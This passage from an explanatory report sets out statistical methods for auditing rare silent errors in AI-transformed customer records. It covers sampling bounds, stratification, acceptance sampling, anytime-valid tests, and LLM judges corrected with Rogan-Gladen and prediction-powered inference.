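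The premise about the reviewer is probably the weakest. If reviewers recognise a share *s* of the wrong records they see, each draw reveals an error with probability *sp* instead of *p*, so the bound becomes about

$$\frac{3}{s\,n}$$

If reviewers recognise only 70% of the wrong records they check (a sensitivity of 70%), the clean sample of 3,000 is compatible with up to about 14,300 wrong records instead of 10,000. The company would have to check about 214,000 records (212,400 with the finite-population formula) for a 95% chance of recognising at least one of the 200 errors, which is a year's work for one person.

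A 70% detection rate could easily be too optimistic. The human inspection studies mentioned earlier found that people missed 16.4% to 30% of errors, and they miss more when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that visual search experiments have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% by making targets rare. People come to expect no target, so they need more evidence before they report one. Radiologists and airport security officers show the same pattern as novices. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Searching images is a different task from comparing two versions of a record, but 20 per million is also far rarer than anything in these experiments.

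An average sensitivity can also hide errors that the reviewer cannot recognise. If reviewers compare the branch office's new dates with the old database, and read 03/04/2021 month-first as the program did, their sensitivity to those 150 errors is zero. They could read all ten million records and still find only the other 50. PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk, because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. The bound therefore applies only to errors that the reviewer's oracle can reveal, and a report of a clean sample should name the oracle as well as the sample size.

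ASTM's formulas allow for known miss rates, but the standard recommends using them only when the false-alarm rate is zero. If an inspector wrongly rejected 10% of good items, a sample of 400 would almost always contain rejected items, even if every item were good. So someone has to check each flagged record against the oracle before counting it as an error.

### Sampling the source as well as the output

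Suppose the transformation also dropped 500 customers. As with the missing Covid-19 tests, even checking every record in the output wouldn't reveal them. PCAOB notes that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment has a matching sale.

Sampling only the source has the opposite blind spot. The auditor draws an old customer record, looks it up in the new system and compares the two. This can reveal dropped and altered records, but not an invented customer, who has no old record to draw. The company needs a sample from each side. (Comparing identifiers can find dropped and invented records without sampling, but only if the transformation preserves identifiers and doesn't split or merge records.)

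Merged records show why it matters whether the auditor samples from the source or the output. In the earlier example, an agent merged the records of a mother and daughter who had separate contracts. If the auditor draws the merged record from the output and compares it only with the mother's old record, everything may match. An auditor who draws the daughter's record from the source and looks for it in the output will find that her contract is missing.

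If both samples contain 3,000 records and are clean, each supports a 95% bound of 0.1%, but the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 10%. To have 95% confidence in both together, the company can calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence, which raises it from 3/*n* to about 3.7/*n*.

The same problem occurs inside records, where a summary can leave out an important fact. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. They tested AI reviewers on pairs of notes, one intact and one with a known error. The reviewers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the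 source and then looked for each one in the note. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The seven that no AI system found were all omissions.

In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share this weakness. Still, it makes sense to give human reviewers the source first and have them look for each important item in the output.

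### Accepting or rejecting the whole job

Sometimes the company only has to decide whether to use the output and doesn't need to know the error rate. Acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, is designed for this decision. In its simplest form, the inspector checks *n* items and rejects the whole batch if more than *c* of them are defective.

In NIST's statistics handbook, *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes a sampling plan by its operating characteristic curve, which gives the probability of accepting the output at each possible error rate. The producer and the consumer choose an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one. The producer's risk is the chance that the plan rejects output with the acceptable rate, and the consumer's risk is the chance that it accepts output with the unacceptable rate. Here the producer might be a contractor that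 ran the agents, and the consumer is the company.

Suppose five errors per million is acceptable and 20 per million is not. The table compares three plans, assuming that reviewers recognise every error.

| Plan | Accepted at 5 per million | Accepted at 20 per million | Accepted at 100 per million | Accepted at 1,000 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check 3,000, allow no errors | 98.5% | 94% | 74% | 5% |
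| Check 149,000, allow no errors | 47% | 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Check 520,000, allow up to five | 96% | 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The smallest plan accepts almost everything. A plan that checks 149,000 records protects the company but would reject the contractor's acceptable work more than half the time. If the plan allows no errors, it can't separate five errors per million from 20 per million unless one party accepts a large risk. To reduce both risks to about 5%, they need to check 520,000 records and tolerate a few errors.

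A factory that rejects a batch can often inspect every item and replace the defective ones. A company can't feasibly do that with ten million records, so it has to find the cause of the errors, rerun the job and draw a new sample. A standard from BSI, the British standards body, covers quality levels measured in defective items per million. It uses earlier samples from the same production process to help choose a sampling plan. This requires a stable process, which a company can't assume if it changes its model or instructions between jobs.

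*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) compares acceptance sampling with estimating the error rate in datasets labelled by people. It reports that project teams often choose sample sizes without a statistical reason, and that small samples give imprecise estimates. If a team checks 100 items from a batch of 1,000 with a true error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate.

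They also simulated audits of two datasets with known errors. For a collection of film reviews with an error rate of 2.01%, their strict setting treated 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point took 992 to 1,993 inspections, depending on the rate assumed in advance. Using a single sample to decide whether to accept or reject the dataset took 682 inspections. A sequential plan, which decides after each item whether to stop, took 462 on average. For a dataset of labelled names with an error rate of 6.42%, the sequential plan needed only about 92 because the high error rate quickly became clear.

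The savings depend on the settings. With looser requirements, one of the interval estimates for the film reviews took 260 inspections, fewer than the 305 for a single accept-or-reject sample. An estimated rate can also be used to predict the cost of the remaining errors or to compare two models, while an "accept" result shows only that the batch passed a particular rule. Klie and colleagues worked with error rates of a few per cent, at least a thousand times higher than the company's, so their savings may not carry over.

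*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats an expert's inspection of an annotator's work as an accept-or-reject test. Using data on which of two AI answers people prefer, it found that the test made more mistakes on a dataset where most preferences were close to 50–50 than on one where they were clearer. An auditor would have the same difficulty with complaints that could reasonably go into either of two categories, because even a perfect worker would often disagree with the expert.

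An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If an auditor recalculates it after every record and stops when the result looks good, the chance of a wrong conclusion can exceed 5%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the auditor stop at any time. It produces a sequence of intervals, with at least a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains the true value. The method also uses AI labels to decide which items people should check, while giving every item some chance of selection.

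On a dataset of human preferences between chatbots, the method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to ten percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. An interval that wide is useful for an error rate of 20%, but it can't distinguish 20 errors per million from 20,000 per million.

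## Choosing which records to inspect

The random sample of 3,000 records had a 5.8% chance of containing even one of the 200 errors. An auditor who suspected the branch office could do far better with 100 records. Of the branch's 5,000 records, 150 have a swapped date, so a random 100 of them have about a 95% chance of including at least one. A random 100 from all ten million have a 0.15% chance. (This assumes that the reviewer has the paper forms or some other oracle that shows the right date.)

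The difference arises because errors with a common cause cluster, and finding one is usually enough to lead the auditor to the cause. The auditor doesn't need to know which office the errors come from. Suppose each of the company's 2,000 files comes from one office, and each office uses one date style. A program can pick one record with an ambiguous date, such as 03/04/2021, from each file. All such records from the office that writes the day first are wrong, so these 2,000 inspections are certain to include an error. A random sample of 2,000 records from the whole collection has a 3% chance of including a swapped date.

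Someone has to think of the date problem before they can search for it. This search would also find almost none of the 50 scattered errors.

### Dividing the records into strata

A stratum is a subgroup of records that the auditor defines before sampling and samples separately. Useful strata group records that a single mistake could affect together. Records from the same source system share its conventions, and records in the same format go through the same parsing. Records can also be grouped by code path, the part of the program that handled them, because a bug in the code for closed accounts affects only closed accounts. If the provider updated the model halfway through the job, records from before and after the update belong in different strata. Different batches also belong in different strata, because a single batch may have run with an incomplete instruction.

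The number of strata grows quickly when the auditor combines these features. Twenty source systems, five formats, four code paths, three model versions and ten batches make 12,000 combinations, and checking 100 records in each would mean 1.2 million inspections. But the auditor can find many bugs with far fewer than 100 records per stratum. If a bug ruins half the records in a stratum, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one ruined record.

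The worse problem is errors concentrated in a subgroup that doesn't match any stratum. Suppose the auditor divides the records into 20 regions of 500,000 and checks 100 in each. One region contains the branch's 150 date errors, but the 100 records checked there have only a 3% chance of including one, the same as 2,000 records drawn from the whole collection. Stratifying by format alone would fail too. If a million records across the company have an ambiguous date, a random 100 of those have a 1.5% chance of including a wrong one. Only stratifying by both office and format isolates the errors. Poorly chosen strata can leave the auditor believing that a region is clean when it isn't, even though the overall estimate is still valid.

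Errors found during an audit can suggest better strata. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011), New Zealand's edition of the international auditing standard, notes that errors often share a feature such as location or period, and that auditors may then extend their checks to every item with that feature. To estimate the new stratum's error rate, the auditor should draw a fresh sample from it, because counting the error that prompted the stratum would inflate the estimate.

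### Estimating the overall rate from strata

Suppose the auditor spends 1,000 of the 3,000 inspections on the branch office and finds 30 errors, then checks 2,000 records from elsewhere and finds none. Pooling them gives 30 errors in 3,000, or 1%, which would mean 100,000 wrong records. That is absurdly high because a third of the inspections went to 0.05% of the records. The correct estimate weights each stratum's error rate by its share of the records:

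$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

Here *N* is the total number of records, *N_h* the number in stratum *h*, and *p̂_h* the error rate in the sample from that stratum. The branch contributes 0.0005 × 3%, or 15 per million, and the other strata contribute zero. This gives an estimate of 150 wrong records, close to the true 200. Stratifying has exposed the date error, but by the rule of three, the 2,000 clean records sampled from the other strata are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.15% there, or about 15,000 wrong records.

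A method called Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of inspections so that the overall estimate varies as little as possible from sample to sample. When each sample is a small part of its stratum, the variance of the estimate is roughly

$$\sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

where *n_h* is the number of inspections in stratum *h*. This is smallest when

$$n_h \propto N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

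so large strata and strata with higher error rates (up to 50%) get more inspections. With the true error rates, 3,000 inspections would split into about 110 in the branch and 2,890 elsewhere. An allocation in proportion to size would give the branch one or two. The 110 would have a 96% chance of revealing the date error, and the standard error of the overall estimate would fall from 82 per million to 42. That is still twice the rate the company wants to measure.

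In practice nobody knows the true rates in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version that first checks a pilot sample of about ten items per stratum, then uses the results to allocate the remaining inspections. A small adjustment keeps a stratum's estimated error rate above zero when its pilot contains no errors. The approach is sensible when errors are common, but a pilot of ten records from the branch would contain no errors 74% of the time. Both strata would then have the same estimated error rate, and the branch would again get only one or two further inspections.

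### Unequal chances of selection

Strata are a special case of a more flexible method, in which every record has its own probability of selection. The auditor can give risky records a higher probability and correct for this afterwards by counting each error as one divided by that probability. If record *i* has probability *π_i*, the estimated number of errors is

$$\hat D = \sum_{i\ \text{found wrong}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

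For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 records look risky. The auditor inspects each risky record with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.1, or about 140 records in total, and finds 10 errors among the risky records and 2 among the others. Dividing each error count by its inspection probability gives an estimate of 10/0.5 + 2/0.1 = 40 errors, or 4% of all records. Without this weighting, the estimated error rate would be 12/140, or 8.6%.

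The weighting works because a wrong record with a selection probability of 0.1 is selected a tenth of the time and counts as ten when it is, so on average it counts once. This holds even if the risk scores don't predict errors, as long as every record has a known selection probability above zero.

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used this method daily for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views times a risk score from the site's safety models (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A small added constant keeps every item's chance above zero. A language model then labels the sampled items, which introduces labeling errors.

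In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% from week to week. It keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare the violations are. If the company with the customer records had a score that raised the share of errors in its sample tenfold, a sample of 3,000 records would have about a 45% chance of including an error, up from 5.8%.

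Giving the risk score too much weight makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Sampling by both views and risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, and squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power, however, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score. With such extreme weights, a low-scoring violation is very unlikely to enter the sample, but one that does counts for a huge number of others. In another simulation, making the scores much worse at separating violations from other content widened the interval by 63%, but the estimates stayed accurate on average.

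### Sampling in proportion to money

Financial auditors have long used this method with money as the weight. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor draws individual dollars at random and examines the accounts that contain them. If three accounts hold $1,000, $9,000 and $90,000, a drawn dollar has about a 90% chance of coming from the largest. The method is still current, and GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), the US government's audit handbook, includes revised example documentation for it.

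The auditor records what fraction of each selected account's amount is wrong. Because the weights cancel out, the simple average of those fractions estimates the share of all the money that is misstated. For example, if the model turned a credit limit of 1,500 into 15,000, 90% of the new amount is wrong. If one of 200 randomly selected dollars lands on that record and the other 199 land on correct ones, the estimate is 0.9/200, or 0.45% of the total.

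In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared sampling transactions by amount, which makes larger ones more likely to be checked, with giving every transaction the same chance. In their simulations, sampling by amount needed far fewer checks to narrow the estimate of the misstated share to an interval five percentage points wide. The advantage was largest when a few transactions accounted for most of the money.

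If the auditor samples in proportion to the new amounts, an error can reduce its own chance of detection. A limit that shrank from 15,000 to 1,500 is a tenth as likely to be selected as it would have been without the error, and one that became zero can't be selected at all. The limit that grew from 1,500 to 15,000 is ten times as likely to be selected. An auditor who has both versions can instead weight each record by the larger of its two amounts. Swapped birthdays and wrong telephone numbers have no amount attached, so the company would have to assign them a cost or sample them separately.

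### Whether a model's confidence marks its errors

A model's own confidence is an imperfect risk score. Choi and colleagues had models answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions, and state the probability that each answer was correct. Answers with higher confidence were generally more accurate, but the stated probabilities were unreliable. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, by 10.1 to 59.6 percentage points.

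Auditors can still use stated confidence to divide records into strata, because the estimate depends on random sampling within each stratum, not on the stated probabilities being right. The researchers took GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 80.54% of them correct, and simulated 5,000 audits for each setting. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when the checks were split equally among strata and 2.46 when they were split in proportion to stratum size. Neyman allocation based on the true variances reduced the error to 2.41.

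By the usual formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. So equal allocation was much worse than ignoring confidence. The best feasible design saved about 50 checks out of 250, a modest gain given that many people would expect confidence to identify the errors.

Confidence is more useful for deciding which outputs people should review and correct. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, set a target such as letting at most 10% of the AI's errors go unreviewed. Their simplest method sends every output below a confidence threshold to an expert and spot-checks the rest with a small known probability. If a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, because that error probably represents many others. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. With a 10% target and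 5% spot checks, an error found by a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below it.

They tested the method and two refinements on screening of harmful AI responses, annotation of interviews, and data labelling. The share of errors that escaped was usually close to the target, although two of the three methods slightly exceeded it on one safety benchmark. The confidence scores in the safety tests were unusually informative. GPT-5.4 judged each response eight times, and on a benchmark of 7,040 responses, the average share of "safe" votes was 0.83 for responses that people considered safe and 0.05 for unsafe ones. About 30% of those responses were unsafe, however, and the guarantee weakens when errors are rare. The gap between the actual and target shares can be as large as

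$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{\text{number of errors}}$$

where *γ* is the spot-check probability and *η* sets how far the threshold moves. For the company's 200 errors and spot checks of 1%, the second term alone allows a gap of 50 percentage points, and the company would still have to review about 100,000 records.

Confidence doesn't help find the date error. An ordinary program converts dates without reporting a confidence level, and a model that assumed month-first dates would probably be just as confident about 03/04/2021 in the branch's records as anywhere else. Confidence is more likely to help find the scattered errors. Suppose half of those 50 errors fall in the 1% of records where the model is least confident. A random sample of 3,000 from that group would have a 53% chance of including at least one, compared with 1.5% for 3,000 from the whole collection. The company can't assume that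 its model's confidence is this informative, so it also has to check some confident outputs, as the spot checks do.

### Looking repeatedly and stopping early

The mathematics behind anytime-valid methods, such as the one by Gao and colleagues described earlier, resembles gambling. Suppose the auditor wants to test the claim that at most 0.1% of the branch's records are wrong, and bets that the true rate is closer to 3%. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar and draws records at random. Each result multiplies the money by its probability at a 3% error rate divided by its probability at 0.1%:

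$$\text{wrong: } \frac{0.03}{0.001} = 30 \qquad\qquad \text{correct: } \frac{0.97}{0.999} \approx 0.971$$

If the error rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. At any lower rate, the auditor loses money on average. In either case, an auditor who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check the balance after every record and reject the claim as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim. One error among the first 14 records is enough to reach $20. Otherwise the auditor needs at least two errors, and at the branch's true rate of 3%, finding two takes 67 records on average.

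Stopping early is much less useful for showing that errors are rare. An auditor who instead bets that the error rate is below 0.1% can multiply their money by at most 1/0.999 with each correct record. Reaching $20 would take 2,995 correct records in a row, as many as the ordinary fixed sample.

To get an interval instead of a yes or no, the auditor can run a separate bet against every possible error rate and discard any rate for which the money reaches $20. *RiLACS* (2021) uses intervals like these to audit elections. Officials draw ballots one at a time and can certify the announced result once every value left in the interval supports it. Shekhar and colleagues apply the same approach to transactions sampled by amount. Their method can also use AI predictions of the errors to narrow the interval, and it automatically gives uninformative predictions little weight.

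Some methods let the auditor choose where to look next as well as when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor repeatedly picks a suspicious subgroup, draws a random case from it, and bets that performance there is below a set threshold. If the auditor's money reaches $20, the auditor has shown that at least one subgroup performs too poorly.

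One test used a system that extracted 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The system's answers matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. An automated auditor that wasn't told the categories still concentrated on those where the system did poorly. In separate simulations with artificially degraded answers to science questions, an auditor that knew which subgroup was weak needed only about 15 to 25 cases to demonstrate the failure.

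Passing such an audit is weaker evidence. In the simulations, audits that used less effective search strategies often passed systems that had a weakness. The experiments also considered only subgroups with at least 5% of the cases. The branch office has 0.05% of the company's records, so even a perfect search with that minimum could miss it.

### Searching for errors and estimating their rate

An audit of this kind can prove that a bad subgroup exists, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it can't estimate average performance, because the auditor deliberately seeks out difficult cases. Picking records by hand has the same limitation. Suppose an experienced clerk reads 500 customer records that look odd and finds 40 errors. That is a good result for a search, but it shows only that there were at least 40 errors. Estimating the total would require weighting the records according to how likely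 the clerk was to pick each one, and nobody knows those probabilities.

GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) says auditors must not project results from a nonrepresentative selection to the items they didn't test. The rule also applies when they find no errors, since they may have suspected the wrong items.

The clerk's work can still contribute to an estimate if the company treats the 500 records as a fully checked stratum. It then draws a random sample from the other 9,999,500, estimates the number of errors there, and adds the 40. It makes sense to search first, because the company will need a new estimate if a discovered cause leads to a rerun.

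## Using AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer can compare all ten million new customer records with the old ones, which people can't. Suppose it catches 90% of the bad records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones, a tenth of the false-alarm rate assumed earlier for a quick automatic check.

### What a flag is worth

The reviewer flags 180 of the 200 wrong records and about 10,000 of the 9,999,800 correct ones. So only 180 of 10,180 flags, or 1.8%, are real. With an error rate *p*, a sensitivity *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are real is

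$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

For half of the flags to mark real errors, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in about 55,600 correct records. By the rule of three, the company would have to run the reviewer on about 167,000 correct records without any false alarms to confirm a rate that low.

Errors make up 1.8% of the flagged records, almost 900 times their share of the whole collection. At 30 seconds each, one person could check all the flagged records in 85 hours, and 180 of them would be wrong. Checking the random sample of 149,000 records would take 1,240 hours, and the sample would contain three errors on average. So the reviewer is very useful for finding errors, as long as someone checks the records it flags.

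### Reviewing the flagged records again

Suppose a second model with the same two rates reviews only the flagged records, and its mistakes are independent of the first model's. It confirms 162 of the 180 real errors and about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms, so 94% of the remaining flags are real. A person can check them in under an hour and a half. But the second model also dismisses 18 real errors, which lowers the combined sensitivity to 81%. The company saves about 83 hours of checking, or 4.6 hours for each real error dismissed. That may not be enough to justify missing those errors if they include credit limits with an extra zero.

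Independence is also optimistic. The first model's false alarms will often be records that are correct but odd, such as a customer whose surname is the name of a town, and a second model may well stumble over the same ones. If it repeats half of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real errors, 171 real errors remain among about 5,170 flags, or 3.3%. The second review has then roughly halved the human work, which is useful but far from the 94% result. Giving the second model different evidence, such as a scan of the paper form, would probably help more than asking for another opinion on the same two records. (A reviewer can also share mistakes with the model that wrote the output, in which case it may not flag them at all.)

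### What the reviewer can see

A model that sees only the new record can judge whether its values are plausible, but silent errors usually produce plausible values. The model has little reason to doubt a credit limit of 15,000 or a telephone number that belongs to someone else. If it also sees the old record, the change from 1,500 to 15,000 is obvious.

However, the old record doesn't show whether the branch office's ambiguous dates put the day or the month first. If the reviewer catches 90% of the 50 scattered errors and none of the 150 swapped dates, its overall sensitivity is 22.5%, and only 0.45% of its flags are real errors. A company that had tested it only on altered amounts and telephone numbers would still believe its sensitivity was 90%. The reviewer would do better if it could also see other records from the same branch, because a date such as 25/04/2021 strongly suggests that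 staff there wrote the day first.

Even with the source in view, a model can be a poor judge of damage. DELEGATE-52 tested whether generic measures could replace its field-specific parsers. In one test, GPT 5.4 rated from 0 to 100 how well each reconstructed document matched the original in meaning. Across 9,851 documents, chosen to cover every field and the full range of scores, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.634 with the parser-based scores. Many of these documents were easy to judge, though, because they were obviously damaged, such as those that were empty or truncated.

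Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original, the correlation was 0.474. Squaring it gives 22%, which is the basis for the paper's statement that generic measures, including the AI judge, captured at most 25% of the variance in its scores. The same calculation gives 40% for the full set, so the 25% limit applies only to the harder cases, which are the ones that resemble silent errors. Simple measures of overlapping text reached a correlation of about 0.40 on these cases at almost no cost.

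The AI judges tended to overrate damaged documents that looked much like the originals. Some of the disagreement may come from the parsers missing things, and grading a whole document is harder than checking one telephone number. The result is still a good reason to measure a reviewer's sensitivity on the actual job. The judge cost about $4 per 1,000 documents, which would be $40,000 for ten million, although customer records are much shorter.

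### Estimating the error rate from the flags

The company may also want to use the flags to estimate how many records are wrong. The raw count of 10,180 is about 50 times too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic and screening tests. If *q* is the share of records that the reviewer flags, it consists of wrong records caught and correct records flagged by mistake:

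$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Moving *f* to the left gives *q* − *f* = (*s* − *f*)*p*, so the error rate is

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, this is (0.00101798 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), which is 0.00002, or 200 wrong records. The estimate is correct here because the false-alarm rate is known exactly. But a small error in that rate would change the estimate a lot, because the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, about 1,018 and 1,000 flags per million. If the company thought the false-alarm rate was 0.101% instead of 0.1%, it would estimate 89 wrong records. At 0.102%, it would estimate minus 22.

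A mistake about sensitivity does much less harm than one about the false-alarm rate. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would change the estimate only from 200 to 225. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for a related method. If *p* is the share of records that are wrong, the bias from a small error in the false-alarm rate is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the bias from an equal error in sensitivity. For 20 wrong records per million, that ratio is about 50,000.

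To estimate the false-alarm rate, people have to check some records that the AI has also reviewed. In a random sample of 3,000, nearly all the records are correct and the expected number of false alarms is three. If the auditor sees two, the corrected estimate is about 3,900 wrong records. With three false alarms the estimate is 200, and with four it is minus 3,500.

The estimate improves only slowly as the sample grows. To reduce the standard error to 10 per million, half the true error rate, the auditor would need about 12 million correct records, more than the company has. People checking a random sample without AI would need only 200,000 records for the same precision. Some uncertainty would remain even if the auditor knew the false-alarm rate exactly. If false alarms occur independently, their number varies by about 100 from one run to the next, which changes the estimated number of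 wrong records by about 110.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many AI verdicts with few human ones, without estimating sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately. People check a random sample, and the auditor calculates how far the AI's verdicts exceed theirs on average. Subtracting this excess from the AI's overall share of flags gives the estimate:

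$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}} = \bar a_{\text{all}} - (\bar a_{\text{sample}} - \bar h_{\text{sample}})$$

Here *ā* is the share of records that the AI flags, in the whole collection or in the sample, and *h̄* is the share of the sample that people find wrong. Suppose the AI flags 0.1018% of the whole collection and three of the 3,000 sampled records (0.1%), and people find all 3,000 correct. The estimate is then 0.1018% − 0.1%, or about 180 wrong records. If the AI had flagged two sampled records instead of three, the estimate would be about 3,500. PPI is right on average however bad the reviewer is, but in this example a single false alarm in the sample changes the estimate by about 3,300 records.

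A refined version, PPI++, gives the AI's verdicts an adjustable weight *λ*:

$$\hat p_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar h_{\text{sample}} + \lambda(\bar a_{\text{all}} - \bar a_{\text{sample}})$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 leaves out the AI's verdicts. For the company's reviewer, the ideal weight is about 0.018. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these methods. The table applies them to 3,000 human checks and ten million verdicts from the same reviewer. It shows standard errors in wrong records per million, so lower is better.

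| True error rate | Human checks alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ with the ideal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,480 | 2,020 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 577 | 670 | 605 | 437 |
| 20 per million | 82 | 642 | 578 | 81 |

When 10% of the records are wrong, PPI++ combines the AI's verdicts with 3,000 human checks to get as much precision as about 25,000 human checks alone. When only 20 records per million are wrong, the AI's ten million verdicts add about as much precision as 48 extra human checks. At that rate, Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI do seven to eight times worse than using the human checks alone.

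Even the small gain from PPI++ is theoretical, because the company would have to estimate the ideal weight from its sample. About 94% of samples of 3,000 records contain no wrong records. In those samples, the AI's verdicts can't correlate with human findings of error, so the estimated weight and the estimated error rate are both zero. The company can then use only the upper bound from the rule of three.

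It is better to treat the flagged records as a stratum and sample from them. If people check a random 1,000 of the 10,180, which takes about eight hours, they will find about 18 errors. That gives an estimate of 180 errors for the stratum, with a standard error of about 40. This check does not cover the 20 wrong records that the AI passed. Even if people checked 3,000 of the unflagged records and found no errors, there could still be almost 10,000 errors among the unflagged records, so the AI reviewer has hardly lowered the upper bound on the total.

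### Which correction works best

In a comparison first released in November 2025, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. They varied the true accuracy from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. They ran each setting 10,000 times, each time with 1,000 answers judged only by the AI and 200 that people had also labelled. At all but a few accuracy values, the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true accuracy. With the Rogan-Gladen correction, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

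They also worked out when human labels alone are more precise than corrected AI verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, human labels alone were more precise for all seven AI judges tested. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that its corrected verdicts were more precise. By the same condition, the customer-record reviewer's corrected verdicts would be more precise than human checks alone only at error rates above about 0.14%, some 70 times the true rate.

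In January 2026, Chen and colleagues compared a wider set of methods. They proved that, in large samples, PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen. Their simulations had 2,000 items, 20 to 200 human labels, and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI intervals. With the weakest judges, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

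Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge three pairs of chatbots, with human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each pair. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

In April 2026, Shen and colleagues proposed restricting the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This introduces a little bias but makes the estimate less variable. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe AI answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. The reduction reached about 30% when they also divided the items into strata by the judge's confidence.

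Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen, because PPI assumes that the human-checked items have the same error rate as the rest. When they held the true accuracy at 50% but varied the accuracy in the human-labelled set from 25% to 75%, PPI became biased and Rogan-Gladen did not. This matters if the company reuses human checks from an earlier job. With a fresh random sample of the current output, the assumption holds and PPI++ is the better choice.

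Rogan-Gladen relies on its own assumption that the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both sets. For the customer records, a change in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.102% between jobs would make the estimate useless. The simulations don't cover errors this rare. Chen and colleagues tested no rates below 10%, Lee and colleagues tested none between 0 and 5%, and the main simulations by Shen and colleagues used rates of 40% to 60%.

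### Limits on auditing better models

In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) argues that models become harder to audit as they improve. The paper's theorems concern calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For example, if a model reports 99% confidence on 1,000 records and gets 970 right, the gap at that confidence level is two percentage points. The company wants to count wrong records, which is a different quantity, so not all of the paper's conclusions apply.

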